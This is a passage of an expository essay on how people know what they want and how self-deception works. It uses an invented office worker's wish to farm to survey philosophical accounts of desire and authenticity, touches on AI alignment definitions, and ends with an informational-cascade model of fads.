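# Knowing what one really wants, and judging whether others are honest with themselves

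## The two questions and the terms they need

Philosophers and psychologists study how people find out what they want, how they get it wrong, and how far anyone else can check. They also study the closely related problem of self-deception, in which people hold on to a view of themselves or their situation despite evidence they already have. Both subjects matter to anyone who acts on another person's behalf, because helpers usually start from what the person says they want.

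Daniel, an invented example, works in an office in a large city. For eight months he has spent his evenings watching videos by people who left the city to keep goats and grow vegetables. One Sunday he says he wants to quit his job and farm, and he asks for help with a resignation letter, a budget and a list of smallholdings he could afford. He might ask an old friend or an AI assistant.

Can Daniel know whether this want is his own, and whether it will last? And can the friend or the assistant know whether Daniel is being honest with himself? These are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Honesty with oneself is a willingness to notice and weigh evidence about oneself, including unwelcome evidence. Daniel might be honest in this way and still be wrong about the farm, because he has never spent a winter on one, or he might avoid every awkward fact and be right by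 luck.

Whether a desire is Daniel's own is also a separate question from whether it lasts. A passing want, one that soon fades, is a real desire while he has it. A want that a parent drilled into him can last for decades. Philosophers dispute what makes a desire "genuine", in the sense of counting as the person's own.

Whether Daniel *should* farm is a separate question. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor 2009) distinguishes finding out what one wants from deciding what to want. According to Lawlor, the two are easily confused because people often don't ask what they want until they have a decision to make. Lawlor's hard cases include whether to stay in a line of work and whether to move to the city, and Daniel's case is nearly the reverse of one of them.

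Daniel and his helper also work from different evidence. In a draft book chapter called *Knowing Yourself*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes a man named Woody who works out that he is fastidious. Woody's friends can go only by what he says and does, while Woody can also draw on the dismay and irritation he feels when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms. Daniel likewise has his daydreams and his dread on Sunday nights. If he describes these to his helper, the helper has only his description and has to judge how honest it is.

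### Desire and preference

Philosophers have no agreed theory of desire. On the most widely held account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have a disposition without acting on it, so eight months without a resignation letter do not prove that Daniel has no desire to farm. He may want his salary more. But this account is too broad. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and who, probably out of nerves, becomes disposed to serve that way. The player plainly doesn't want to double-fault.

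Another account explains desire in terms of pleasure. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming to be the case and to dislike its seeming not to be. Daniel's happy evenings look like good evidence that he wants to farm, though perhaps weaker evidence than he thinks, since so far he has enjoyed watching other people farm. Critics reply that getting what one wants is the usual cause of pleasure and is therefore distinct from it.

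Still others say that to desire something is to believe it is good or, in the version that Stampe and Graham Oddie defend, for it to *appear* good. A person can have the belief without the appearance. Daniel, for example, may believe that filing his taxes early is good even though the idea has no appeal for him. An objection to both versions is that rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

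Holistic theories define desire by a set of features rather than a single one, and attribute a desire to anyone who shows enough of them. A working definition based on this approach is that a desire is a state of wanting something, which disposes a person to pursue it and usually makes it seem attractive. Daniel clearly finds the farm attractive, but it is less clear how far he is disposed to pursue it, and a request for a resignation letter is some of the first evidence.

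For a helper, a few distinctions among desires probably matter more than the choice of theory. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, while a merely instrumental desire is for something only as a means. If Daniel wants the farm only to escape his manager, a transfer to another department would serve him as well and require him to give up much less. A standing desire is one a person has even when it plays no part in their thoughts or actions. Someone can want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and then. So if Daniel forgets about goats for two weeks, that is weak evidence that he no longer wants the farm. The strength of a desire is hard to judge for a similar reason. A parent's readiness to act for a child varies with mood and tiredness, but it would be odd to conclude that the parent's desire for the child's welfare varies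 too. Likewise, a bad week at the office may make Daniel readier to act on his desire for the farm without making that desire stronger.

A preference, unlike a desire, compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Daniel can want the farm and also want his salary, his flat and his football on Thursdays, with no contradiction. Strict preference leaves no room for that. Writing X ≻ Y for "X is better than Y in Daniel's eyes", the rule is

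X ≻ Y → ¬(Y ≻ X)

so that if he prefers the farm to the city he does not also prefer the city to the farm. "I want to farm" therefore omits something a helper badly needs, which is what Daniel would give up for it.

Daniel may not have an answer. Preference rankings can have several kinds of gaps. Sometimes a ranking is already there and the person would find it by thinking or looking harder. Sometimes the person could complete the ranking in several ways and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes the goods have no common measure, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids or of the giant panda would be worse. If Daniel's gap is of the second kind, there is no hidden fact for him to discover, and a helper who asks leading questions may supply the answer. Economists often infer preferences from what people choose and call the result revealed preference, but Daniel's choices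 so far show only that he goes to the office and watches videos.

### Mundane and substantial self-knowledge

People often know what they want without trouble. In *What Do You Really Want?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Cassam gives the example of a diner who tells the waiter he would like a gin and tonic. It would seem absurd for a companion to ask how he knows. Cassam calls this mundane self-knowledge and contrasts it with substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, complex emotions and fundamental desires. Cassam (2015) calls the mundane kind "trivial" and gives the example of knowing that you believe you are wearing socks.

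Substantial self-knowledge takes effort and is fallible. Other people can reasonably challenge it, and it is hard to separate from the person's picture of who they are. All of this applies when Daniel says "I want to farm". The sentence has the same grammar as "I want a gin and tonic", and he may say it with the same confidence, but he is also claiming something about what he values and what sort of life would suit him. If he has begun to think of himself as someone who sees through city life, doubts about the farm are also doubts about that self-image.

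Cassam thinks the difference is one of degree. In his view, even the diner infers what he wants from evidence, such as the imagined taste or the memory of last night's drink, but does so too fast to notice. The diner can be wrong, and may realize when the glass arrives that he wanted something else. Lawlor also sees a spectrum, with "Do I want to buy these shoes?" somewhere along it.

Carruthers (2015), reviewing Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, agrees that both kinds of self-knowledge rest on evidence, but argues that if so, no principled line divides them. Carruthers also thinks Cassam focuses too narrowly on facts about the individual, because some of the most valuable self-knowledge comes from general findings about how human minds work. One such finding is that moods affect people's decisions even when the moods have unrelated causes. Carruthers doubts that people have an obvious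 way to separate their feeling about what they are deciding from the feeling produced by the weather, the context or their mood, and is unsure that it is possible at all.

The missing line is a problem for a theory of self-knowledge, but less of a problem for Daniel's helper, who only needs to know roughly how far to trust what Daniel says. A waiter can just bring the gin a diner orders, because if the diner was wrong about wanting it, he loses a few minutes and the price of the drink.

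### Four ways "I want this" can mislead

A self-report is what a person tells others or themselves about their own desires or reasons. Daniel's self-report could mislead in at least four ways, and it would sound the same in each case.

Daniel could be lying. Suppose his employer is about to dismiss him, and he tells his friend that he wants to farm, though he doesn't, so that he can leave with his pride intact. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. A sincere statement can therefore be false without being a lie. The definition also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person, which rules out goldfish, dogs and robots. If Daniel typed the same untruth to the AI assistant and regarded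 it as a machine, he would not strictly be lying to it, though his words would be just as misleading.

Daniel could be sincere and still not know his own state of mind. Lawlor describes a young mother, Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy at an acquaintance's pregnancy. Then she may notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and that she wants to have him all over again. Daniel might similarly notice that his daydreams contain no animals, mud or accounts, only a long morning in which nobody emails him. In that case he does want something, but has misidentified it. We don't need a motive to explain the mistake, because he has misread rather ambiguous evidence.

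Daniel could also want the farm, know that he wants it, and be wrong about what having it would be like. Gilbert and Wilson (2006), in *Miswanting*, describe wanting as a prediction of liking: someone who says "I want a doughnut" is more or less promising to like it. This seems too narrow as a definition of desire, since people can want things they do not expect to enjoy, such as the truth about an illness. But it fits how a helper would normally understand Daniel, who sounds as though he expects to be happier on a goat farm. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, report that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to future events, partly because they forget how much else will be going on. Daniel pictures the first harvest but not the dentist, the broken van and his mother's phone calls, which will still be part of his life in the country.

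The last possibility is self-deception, which means holding a false or unsupported view because one is motivated to, despite having evidence against it. Suppose Daniel once spent two weeks on a cousin's farm and hated it, and later let an allotment go to weeds. He blames the weather for the first and a busy year for the second. His firm has just passed him over for promotion, and "I was never meant for an office" is easier to accept than "I am not very good at this". When his friend mentions the allotment, he changes the subject.

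In the minimal description given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a motive or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Daniel's changing the subject may be such behavior. The motive separates this Daniel from the one who merely misread his daydreams. The contrary evidence is supposed to separate him from a wishful thinker, who also believes what he would like to be true. But philosophers disagree about whether a self-deceiver must recognize that evidence or need only have more evidence against the belief than for it. They also disagree about whether people deceive themselves on purpose.

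These cases can overlap, but they call for different responses. A self-deceiver may well need a rosy forecast to keep going, and someone who starts with a lie can come to believe it. A month of unpaid farm work in February would do a lot to correct a wrong forecast but very little about a lie. If Daniel is deceiving himself, he might come home and blame the weather again.

### Acting for someone else

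Anyone who acts for Daniel has to decide whether to act on what he says he wants. A friend asked to draft his resignation letter can take him at his word, or refuse because he doesn't seem to mean it or soon won't. If the friend refuses and is wrong, Daniel bears the consequences. An AI assistant faces the same choice with many people at once, and usually knows less about each of them than an old friend would.

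For AI systems, this problem falls under alignment. Broadly, an AI system is aligned with people when it does what they want or what is good for them, and researchers disagree about which of these the term means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals behind the term. Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, some that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and some that very capable future systems do not pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Daniel's request falls mainly under the first ideal, defined as an AI doing "that which we want it to do", but what Daniel wants is in doubt.

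Replacing "want" with "intention" does not help much. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient (2026)* notes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. For Daniel, these might be the letter, a life outdoors, contentment, and whatever he would approve after a year of thought. An assistant could satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards. Daniel may say he was only letting off steam if the farm fails, or that he had always known he wanted it if the farm thrives. The paper sensibly proposes fixing the target in advance, but someone still has to choose it.

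The literature often leaves that choice vague. Desires, intentions, preferences and values all appear as possible goals of alignment, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely deal explicitly with the difference between preferences and values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual formula about human intentions or values also leaves open whose they are. In Daniel's case, anyone who shares his rent has a stake in that question too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences come in layers and change over time, so a system that fits itself to a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It also objects that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one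 that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. Under that definition, a video service that showed Daniel videos of farms for eight months and then found him one to buy would count as well aligned.

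## What makes a desire a person's own

Even if eight months of videos gave Daniel his want, it could still be his own. People pick up most of their desires from somewhere. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) imagines borrowing a CD from a friend who hopes to make him love Handel. If the plan works, his love of Handel still seems his own, even though it began with someone else's scheme. But if a hypnotist makes someone want to give all their money to a cult, most people would say that the want doesn't really belong to the victim, though it also began with someone else's scheme.

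Philosophers have proposed at least five criteria for what makes a desire a person's own. It might be that the desire lasts, that the person endorses it, that it arose in the right way, that it would survive full information, or that its object really attracts the person. Philosophers who defend different criteria are often asking different questions, such as who a person is, what makes a will free, or which desires a person benefits from satisfying. So a desire could be someone's own in one sense and not in another, and a friend who says "that's not what you really want" could mean any of five things.

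### Persistence

Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, distinguish the strength of a desire from its stability. Strength is a matter of how much someone would give up for a thing now. Stability is a matter of how well the desire holds up under experience, new information and reflection. Someone might want to watch late-night films exactly as much as they want to play the guitar, and yet a little thought might put them off the films and not the guitar. The argument for treating stable, or "robust", desires as a person's own goes roughly like this:

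1. People have distinctive personalities, which lead others to live with them or to avoid them.
2. Stable desires help to make up a personality, and desires that come and go do not.
3. So a person's stable desires are the ones that they, and others, can correctly identify them with.

Sayre-McCord and Smith mention enthusiasts who take up one craze after another and say each time that they have found what they were looking for. Their friends soon stop believing them. If Daniel already owns a kayak, a loom and an unused bread oven, his friend has some reason to doubt that he really wants goats.

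But a desire can last for bad reasons. Addiction, childhood trauma or an obsessive disorder can sustain a desire for decades, whatever the person learns. An alcoholic may hate her drinking yet want to drink every day for forty years. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that her desire to drink is a central part of who she is, and think she would be disingenuous to disown it. They reply that they are describing her, and that the stability of a desire doesn't settle whether she has reason to have it or whether she is free when she acts on it. This position is consistent but gives little guidance to people who want to help her, since they wouldn't give her a drink just because her desire for it is stable.

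Their treatment of short-lived desires is harder to accept. They describe a student who comes home from college every couple of months with new ideals. She is first a vegetarian and a socialist, then a vegan and a communist, then a liberal who eats shellfish, and finally a libertarian who eats meat. They allow that she may be changing her mind for good reasons, because she keeps thinking as people challenge her. On their account none of these desires is her own, although she might have thought hard about each of them. The best reply is that they don't claim to have found the only sense of "one's own", and they accept that a person can willingly own a desire in some other sense.

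They also distinguish a desire that has survived from one that would survive a test, and they rely mainly on the second idea. Daniel's eight months are evidence that his desire has lasted, but weaker evidence that it would survive a test, because he spent them on a sofa and nothing happened that might have put him off.

### Endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Someone can want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and wish they didn't want one (a second-order desire). A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving, to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. Second-order volitions matter more. To have one is to want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

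Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts. One hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. A third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The argument from the unwilling addict is this:

1. He wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and in a literal sense both desires are his.
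2. He is not neutral between them, because he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him.
3. By wanting this he identifies himself with the desire to abstain and withdraws from the craving.
4. So the desire to abstain is more truly his own, even though the craving always wins.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and if he forms a third-order desire to settle this, he might not care about that one either. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson calls this arbitrary, because refusing to go up another level doesn't explain why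 the level where the person stopped has any special connection with them.

Watson replaces higher-order desires with a distinction between desiring a thing and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are, roughly, the principles and aims they would say make up a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. Watson adds that people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. That seems true of Daniel, who is more likely to wonder whether farming is a good way to live than whether he approves of his longing for goats.

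Watson notes that some desires temporarily colour a person's judgment, which is why his cool moment matters. The person thinks the object of the desire is worthwhile while the desire lasts, but not before or afterwards, and may regret having been swayed. Daniel asked for his resignation letter on a Sunday, when he dreads the office most. If he thinks on Wednesday afternoon that farming would be a good life, that is better evidence of what he values than his request on Sunday.

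Michael Bratman answers the regress differently. According to a review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of his essays, he agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires cannot show what a person really wants. He therefore adds policies, which are standing intentions to treat a certain desire as a reason when deciding what to do. Policies have a better claim than further desires to settle what a person really wants, because they organise the person's life over time. If Daniel had such a policy about the farm, it would probably show in what he did. He might refuse a two-year lease on his flat, or spend his holidays learning to milk.

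Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that policies are enough to make a desire a person's own. They ask whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If so, the policy doesn't seem to make the desire the person's own in any important sense. If not, having the policy probably amounts to judging that the desire is a reason, and Bratman's view comes close to Watson's.

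The hardest case for all three philosophers may be Huckleberry Finn, whom Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is wrong. He doesn't endorse his desire to help, doesn't value it and has no policy in its favour. Yet he wants to help because he can see that Jim is a human being like himself, and it would be strange to call this desire foreign to him. A defender of endorsement can reply that Huck had only the opinions of a slaveholding town to think with, and might have approved of his desire if he had thought it through with the relevant information. This is a good reply, but it makes endorsement depend on what a person would think if they were better informed, which is a different criterion.

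Another question is whether it matters where an endorsement comes from. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. On this view, the addict's approval counts, whatever produced his addiction. Anyone who thinks it matters that another person caused the addiction needs a criterion that considers how the desire arose.

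### History

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes tells herself that they were sour anyway. Jon Elster used the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which change because an option is out of reach, although the person gives some other reason for the change. Colburn gives the example of a woman whose workplace is thoroughly sexist. She once hoped to run the company, but now she sincerely prefers a less powerful job. She might endorse that preference without hesitation, and it could last until she retires.

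It is surprisingly hard to say what has gone wrong with her preference, and Colburn works through several suggestions. An outside cause can't be the problem, since hearing Handel is an outside cause too. Another person's influence can't be the problem either, or almost nobody would have a preference of their own. She was unaware of the preference forming, but that isn't enough. A man might wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis, perhaps because of a photograph he has forgotten, and there need be nothing wrong with that.

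The philosopher John Christman has proposed a more careful historical test. As Colburn summarizes it, the test requires that the person did not resist the desire's development, or would not have resisted had they noticed it. Their lack of resistance must not come from something that limits their capacity to reflect. Their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and they must have no obvious conflict of desires that seriously affects what they do. Colburn thinks this test may well pick out the right preferences but fails to explain why their history matters.

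Colburn's own answer is that a preference is inauthentic when it has a covert explanation, meaning one that is necessarily hidden from the person. Let E be a set of true propositions about how the preference came about. The explanation is covert if

(a) E, together with general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the preference;

(b) the person does not believe E; and

(c) it could not happen that (a) held and the person believed E.

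Condition (c) matters most because it distinguishes the climber's desire from the fox's preference. The forgotten photograph of Ben Nevis meets (a) and (b), but the climber could learn about it and still want to climb for the same reason. The fox could not sincerely say "I don't want those grapes, and the reason is that I can't jump high enough" and keep her preference as it was.

The argument for the criterion starts from the authority that people have over their own lives:

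1. A person's own view of what matters has some authority over what makes their life go well.
2. Ordinarily, the reasons a person gives for a preference are also the ones that a well-placed observer would give.
3. When the true explanation has to stay hidden, the person's reasons do not explain the preference, however sincerely they offer them.
4. So the preference lacks the authority that the person's own view would normally give it.

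Colburn illustrates the test with a story about a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The marketing researcher behind the story later admitted to faking it, but it still works as a thought experiment. Suppose someone tells a member of the audience that the advertisements made her want ice cream. She may stop wanting it. She may find that she has other good reasons to want it, in which case the advertisements probably weren't the cause. Or she may still want it but resent the desire.

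A friend could try something similar with Daniel by pointing out that the farm videos began the week his firm refused him a promotion. Daniel might agree and still want to farm, or he might stop wanting to. One weakness of this method is that the friend is only guessing. A confident but false explanation could talk Daniel out of a good desire, and if the explanation is true, he may refuse to believe it.

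Some people adapt their desires knowingly. Suppose the woman in the sexist company says, "I stopped wanting the top job because they would never give it to a woman, and I've come to like the one I have." She has hidden nothing from herself, so her preference passes the test. This will seem wrong to anyone who objects to adaptive preferences because they help injustice to continue. Colburn replies that this objection is to the injustice and has nothing directly to do with authenticity. That seems right, and we can condemn the company without telling the woman that she doesn't know what she wants.

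Another problem is that Colburn's definition may class many preferences as inauthentic. Under it, an explanation is covert if it has even one part that the person could not believe while keeping the preference. Many preferences shaped by ordinary advertising may have such explanations, and so may the low expectations that some working-class students have of university. Colburn accepts that inauthentic preferences could be very common.

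### Full information

Another possible criterion is that what a person really wants is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose Daniel badly wants a particular smallholding and then learns that its well is dry. He would probably stop wanting it at once, and might say that he never wanted a farm without water. People want things because of what they believe about them, and those beliefs are often wrong. If learning the truth would end a want, the person wanted something that wasn't there.

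Sayre-McCord and Smith consider a related view, on which thinking something desirable means believing that a desire for it would survive experience, information and reflection. The idea has also influenced work on AI, where a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew more.

Daniel's desire for the farm with the dry well was mistaken, but it was still his own, and no one else had put it there. Using informed desires as the test of ownership would oddly imply that it wasn't his. Informed desires may be a better guide to what would be good for him than to which of his present desires are his own.

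The more serious objection concerns the person who would have all this information. To know what thirty years of farming would be like, and thirty more years in the office, Daniel would have to take in far more than any human being can. He might end up bored by both, or devoted to some third way of life that doesn't interest him now. It is unclear why the actual Daniel should care what this stranger wants. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Peter Railton, who argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person would find attractive. Otherwise we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Railton was discussing theories of well-being in general, but his point also counts against informed desires if they don't connect with the person who is supposed to benefit. Heathwood considers theories based on idealized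 desires untenable, and refers readers to work by David Sobel and Connie Rosati for some of the reasons.

The best reply is to ask instead what the informed Daniel would want for the Daniel who exists now, with his present tastes and finances. This is like asking advice from a friend who has already tried both lives. It helps, but it assumes that the informed Daniel would care about the actual one and still understand him.

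It also helps to require less information than full knowledge of both lives. For his informed opinion to be useful, Daniel needs to know what the work is like in February, what such farms earn, and how often he would see his friends. He would still be recognisably Daniel after learning those things.

### Real attraction

The working definition of desire combined pursuit with attraction, which Heathwood treats as two separate senses of the word. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anyone who does something voluntarily must have wanted to do it. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, wanting something means finding it appealing and looking forward to it with at least some enthusiasm.

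Heathwood borrows a case from Justin Gosling to illustrate the difference. A man has worked indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. Then he gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and, with a sinking heart, visits him instead. Because he chose to visit, he wanted to do so more than he wanted to walk, in the behavioural sense. But he could also truthfully say that he hadn't wanted to visit at all.

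The argument that only genuine attraction bears on a person's well-being relies on cases where someone is disposed to do something without being attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees, though he doesn't enjoy the music or look forward to the click. If satisfying a mere disposition were good for him, he would benefit every time he turned on a radio. Heathwood thinks he clearly doesn't, because he isn't attracted to turning on radios.

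Heathwood offers this as a theory of well-being, and the claim that only genuine attractions are a person's own goes further. That claim is plausible for the man with the radios, who might well say that his behaviour has nothing to do with him, but much less plausible for the man who gives up his walk to make the visit. He may care more about being a decent friend than about anything else in his life. If so, his desire to visit is fully his own by Watson's standard, even though nothing about the afternoon appeals to him.

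Heathwood has a good reply as far as well-being is concerned. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but tell your friend to take it. You did what you chose, yet we want to say you gave something up. We can say this only if what benefits you depends on what attracts you rather than on what you choose. So attraction seems to be a good guide to what a person would enjoy or miss, but a poor guide to what they stand for. A helper who attended only to attraction would keep telling conscientious people that they didn't really want to do their duty.

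Heathwood also considers a being with no feelings at all that plays chess to win but doesn't mind losing. Some readers will feel that winning is good for it. Heathwood suspects that they are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings and even cries. Winning does not benefit a being without feelings.

Attraction can also have any source. Heathwood counts desires that are not autonomous, and accepts that a drug with no bad effects could benefit an addict who was really drawn to it, even if he wished he weren't addicted. The hypnotist's victim might likewise be delighted at the thought of giving money to the cult. Anyone who thinks her desire isn't her own must deny that attraction is enough to make a desire a person's own.

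### Lasting wants and genuine wants

By these criteria, a want can last a lifetime without being fully the person's own. The woman who gave up on running her company might prefer a smaller job for thirty years, but if the true explanation has to stay hidden from her, the preference is inauthentic on Colburn's account. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. They are persistent and easy to explain, but he sees no reason to act on them. Similarly, someone raised to believe that divorce is always wicked may recoil from it long after concluding that there is no reason to stay married.

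Suppose Daniel wants noodles for dinner tonight, and the desire will be gone by nine o'clock. He is happy to have it, knows it began when he walked past a restaurant, knows what noodles taste like, and is looking forward to them. His desire passes every test except persistence, and it may even pass a sensible version of that one. If a robust desire is one that would survive information and reflection, his could be robust until he eats.

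This suggests that how long a desire lasts matters to a helper for a different reason. A desire for a farm has to last for years, much longer than a desire for dinner. If Daniel's longing for the farm fades next spring, he will still have forty goats to look after, even though the longing may have been entirely his own.

### What observers read into the true self

Colburn thinks it helps very little to explain ownership of desires in terms of a "true self", as people often do. If the true self consists of a person's authentic desires, we still need to know which those are. If it exists before any desires, someone has to explain what it is and how anyone could find out about it. In *Authenticity and Self-Knowledge*, Feldman and Hazlett object similarly when smokers say they don't "really" want to smoke. They think it would be clearer for these smokers to say that they want to smoke but think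 they would be better off without that desire. Feldman and Hazlett also warn that searching for the true self can leave people open to wishful thinking and charismatic gurus.

Experiments by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and their colleagues raise a further problem, which concerns how people use the idea. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, sets out the pattern with three versions of a story about a woman called Sandra:

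- In one version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people judge that the craving is not part of her true self. So far this fits Frankfurt's theory.
- In another, heroin revolts her, but her friends all use it and she wishes she could lose her aversion and join them. Now she rejects the aversion, and people tend to place it in her true self anyway.
- In the last, Sandra is choosing between two subjects at university. She stays up at night reading about one of them, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to study the other. Most people, according to Knobe, see the unreflective desire as more truly hers.

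If people judged by Sandra's own approval, they would always side with her reflective wish. Knobe's explanation is that people assume the true self draws a person towards what is good, so they attribute to it whichever desire they themselves think is good. Knobe gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how often an observer's values would change the verdict on a real person.

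Still, the finding should worry anyone who judges another person's wants. A friend who thinks city life is empty may feel sure that the real Daniel is the one watching goats at midnight, while a friend who thinks it reckless to give up a salary may feel equally sure that the real Daniel is the sensible one who has gone to work for eight months. Each would see this as an insight into Daniel, when it might mostly reflect their own views about farming. A friend with no opinion about farming could also be misled, because Daniel's evenings look a lot like Sandra's late nights with her books, and people seem inclined to trust that sort of urge over the person's considered doubts.

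Philosophers' judgments about whether a desire is a person's own may also depend on whether they think the desire is good. Frankfurt's main examples are drug addicts, and Knobe says that it is cheating to test a theory of endorsement on desires that readers already think are bad. The example of Huckleberry Finn may have a similar effect in the opposite direction, since readers are glad that he helps Jim. This weakens the evidence that philosophers draw from such cases, but it doesn't refute their theories. A claim about what makes a will free could be true even if people's judgments about true selves followed some other rule.

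A friend helping Daniel can roughly check their own judgment by reversing the case. Suppose Daniel had inherited a farm, spent his evenings watching videos about offices, and asked for help to sell the goats and move to the city. If, on the same evidence, the friend would call the farm Daniel's real desire in the original case but the office a mere escape in this one, the friend's own values are probably deciding the judgment, though the check can't show which judgment is right.

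With that caution, the criteria give the following results for Daniel as he stands.

| Criterion | The farm is Daniel's own want if | Result on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | the want would hold up under experience, information and reflection | Leans yes. It has lasted eight months, but nothing has tested it. |
| Endorsement | he wants this desire to move him, values the life in a cool moment, or plans around it | Unclear. He asked for the letter on a Sunday and has made few plans. |
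| History | no part of the true explanation has to stay hidden from him | Probably yes if the videos explain it. No if it depends on a disappointment at work that he could not admit to and still want the farm. |
| Full information | he would still want it if he knew about the work, the income and the isolation | Unknown. Videos have taught him little about any of these. |
| Real attraction | the prospect of farming appeals to him | Yes, if what appeals to him is the farm and not just a morning without email. |

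## How wants spread between people, and why some fade

Daniel got the idea of keeping goats from strangers on a screen, and his friend might reasonably suspect a fad. A fad is a want that many people take up quickly, largely because others have it, and soon drop. Daniel's appetite for noodles doesn't last the evening, but it isn't a fad because he didn't get it from other people. It is just a passing want. Coffee isn't a fad either. Many people started drinking it because others did, but the habit has lasted for centuries.

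Other people could lead Daniel to say he wants a farm in at least four ways. He might treat the choices of those who left the city as evidence that leaving is a good idea. He might admire one of them and want whatever that person has. He might fear being left out if his own friends were moving to the country one by one. Or he might not want a farm at all, and say he does because everyone in his football team says they want one. These often occur together, but they make wants fade for different reasons.

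### Learning from other people's choices

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how sensible people who don't enjoy conforming can still end up copying one another on very little evidence. An informational cascade begins when earlier people's choices make it best for a person to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

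Suppose that moving to a smallholding either would or wouldn't make people like Daniel happier, and that both are equally likely at first. Several friends decide in turn whether to move. Each has spent one weekend on a farm, which gives them a hint that is right two times in three. They can see what the friends before them chose, but not how those friends' weekends went.

- Maya decides first, with only her own hint to go on. If it favours the farm, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour, and she moves.
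- Tom sees Maya move and can work out what her hint was. If his own hint agrees, the odds are 4 to 1. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and we can assume that he breaks the tie by following his own. Either way, his choice reveals his hint.
- Priya sees both of them move. Even if her own weekend was miserable, the odds in favour of the farm are

(1/1) × (2/1) × (2/1) × (1/2) = 2/1

so she moves too.

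The next friend sees three people move, but can work out that Priya would have moved whatever her weekend was like. Priya's choice therefore adds no information, so the next friend is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after that, and a hundred people might move to the country based only on the first two people's weekends.

They will sometimes be wrong. The chance that the first two hints are both right is 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the hints cancel out and the next two people start afresh. So the chance that the cascade settles on the wrong option is

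(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

This follows from a general formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). If p is the accuracy of each hint, the chance of a correct cascade is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). In the 1992 version of the model, people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to two in seven.

Priya is right to follow the others, because she will be wrong one time in five, rather than the one time in three she would be if she relied on her weekend alone. But the people behind her then can't learn from her hint. If a hundred people shared their hints before anybody moved, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

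A cascade is also easy to break. However many people have moved, the evidence they share amounts to only two hints, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a newspaper reports on one unhappy smallholder, and the report is as reliable as a weekend's visit. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and the next person whose own weekend went badly is back at even odds and stays in town. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, hints are right nine times in ten and there is a 5% chance that the better option changes after the hundredth person, but the chance that the crowd changes direction is more than 9%. Crowds can therefore reverse even when the options haven't changed, because people were never very sure the original choice was right. Small shocks are much less likely to move people who conform because they fear punishment or like conforming.

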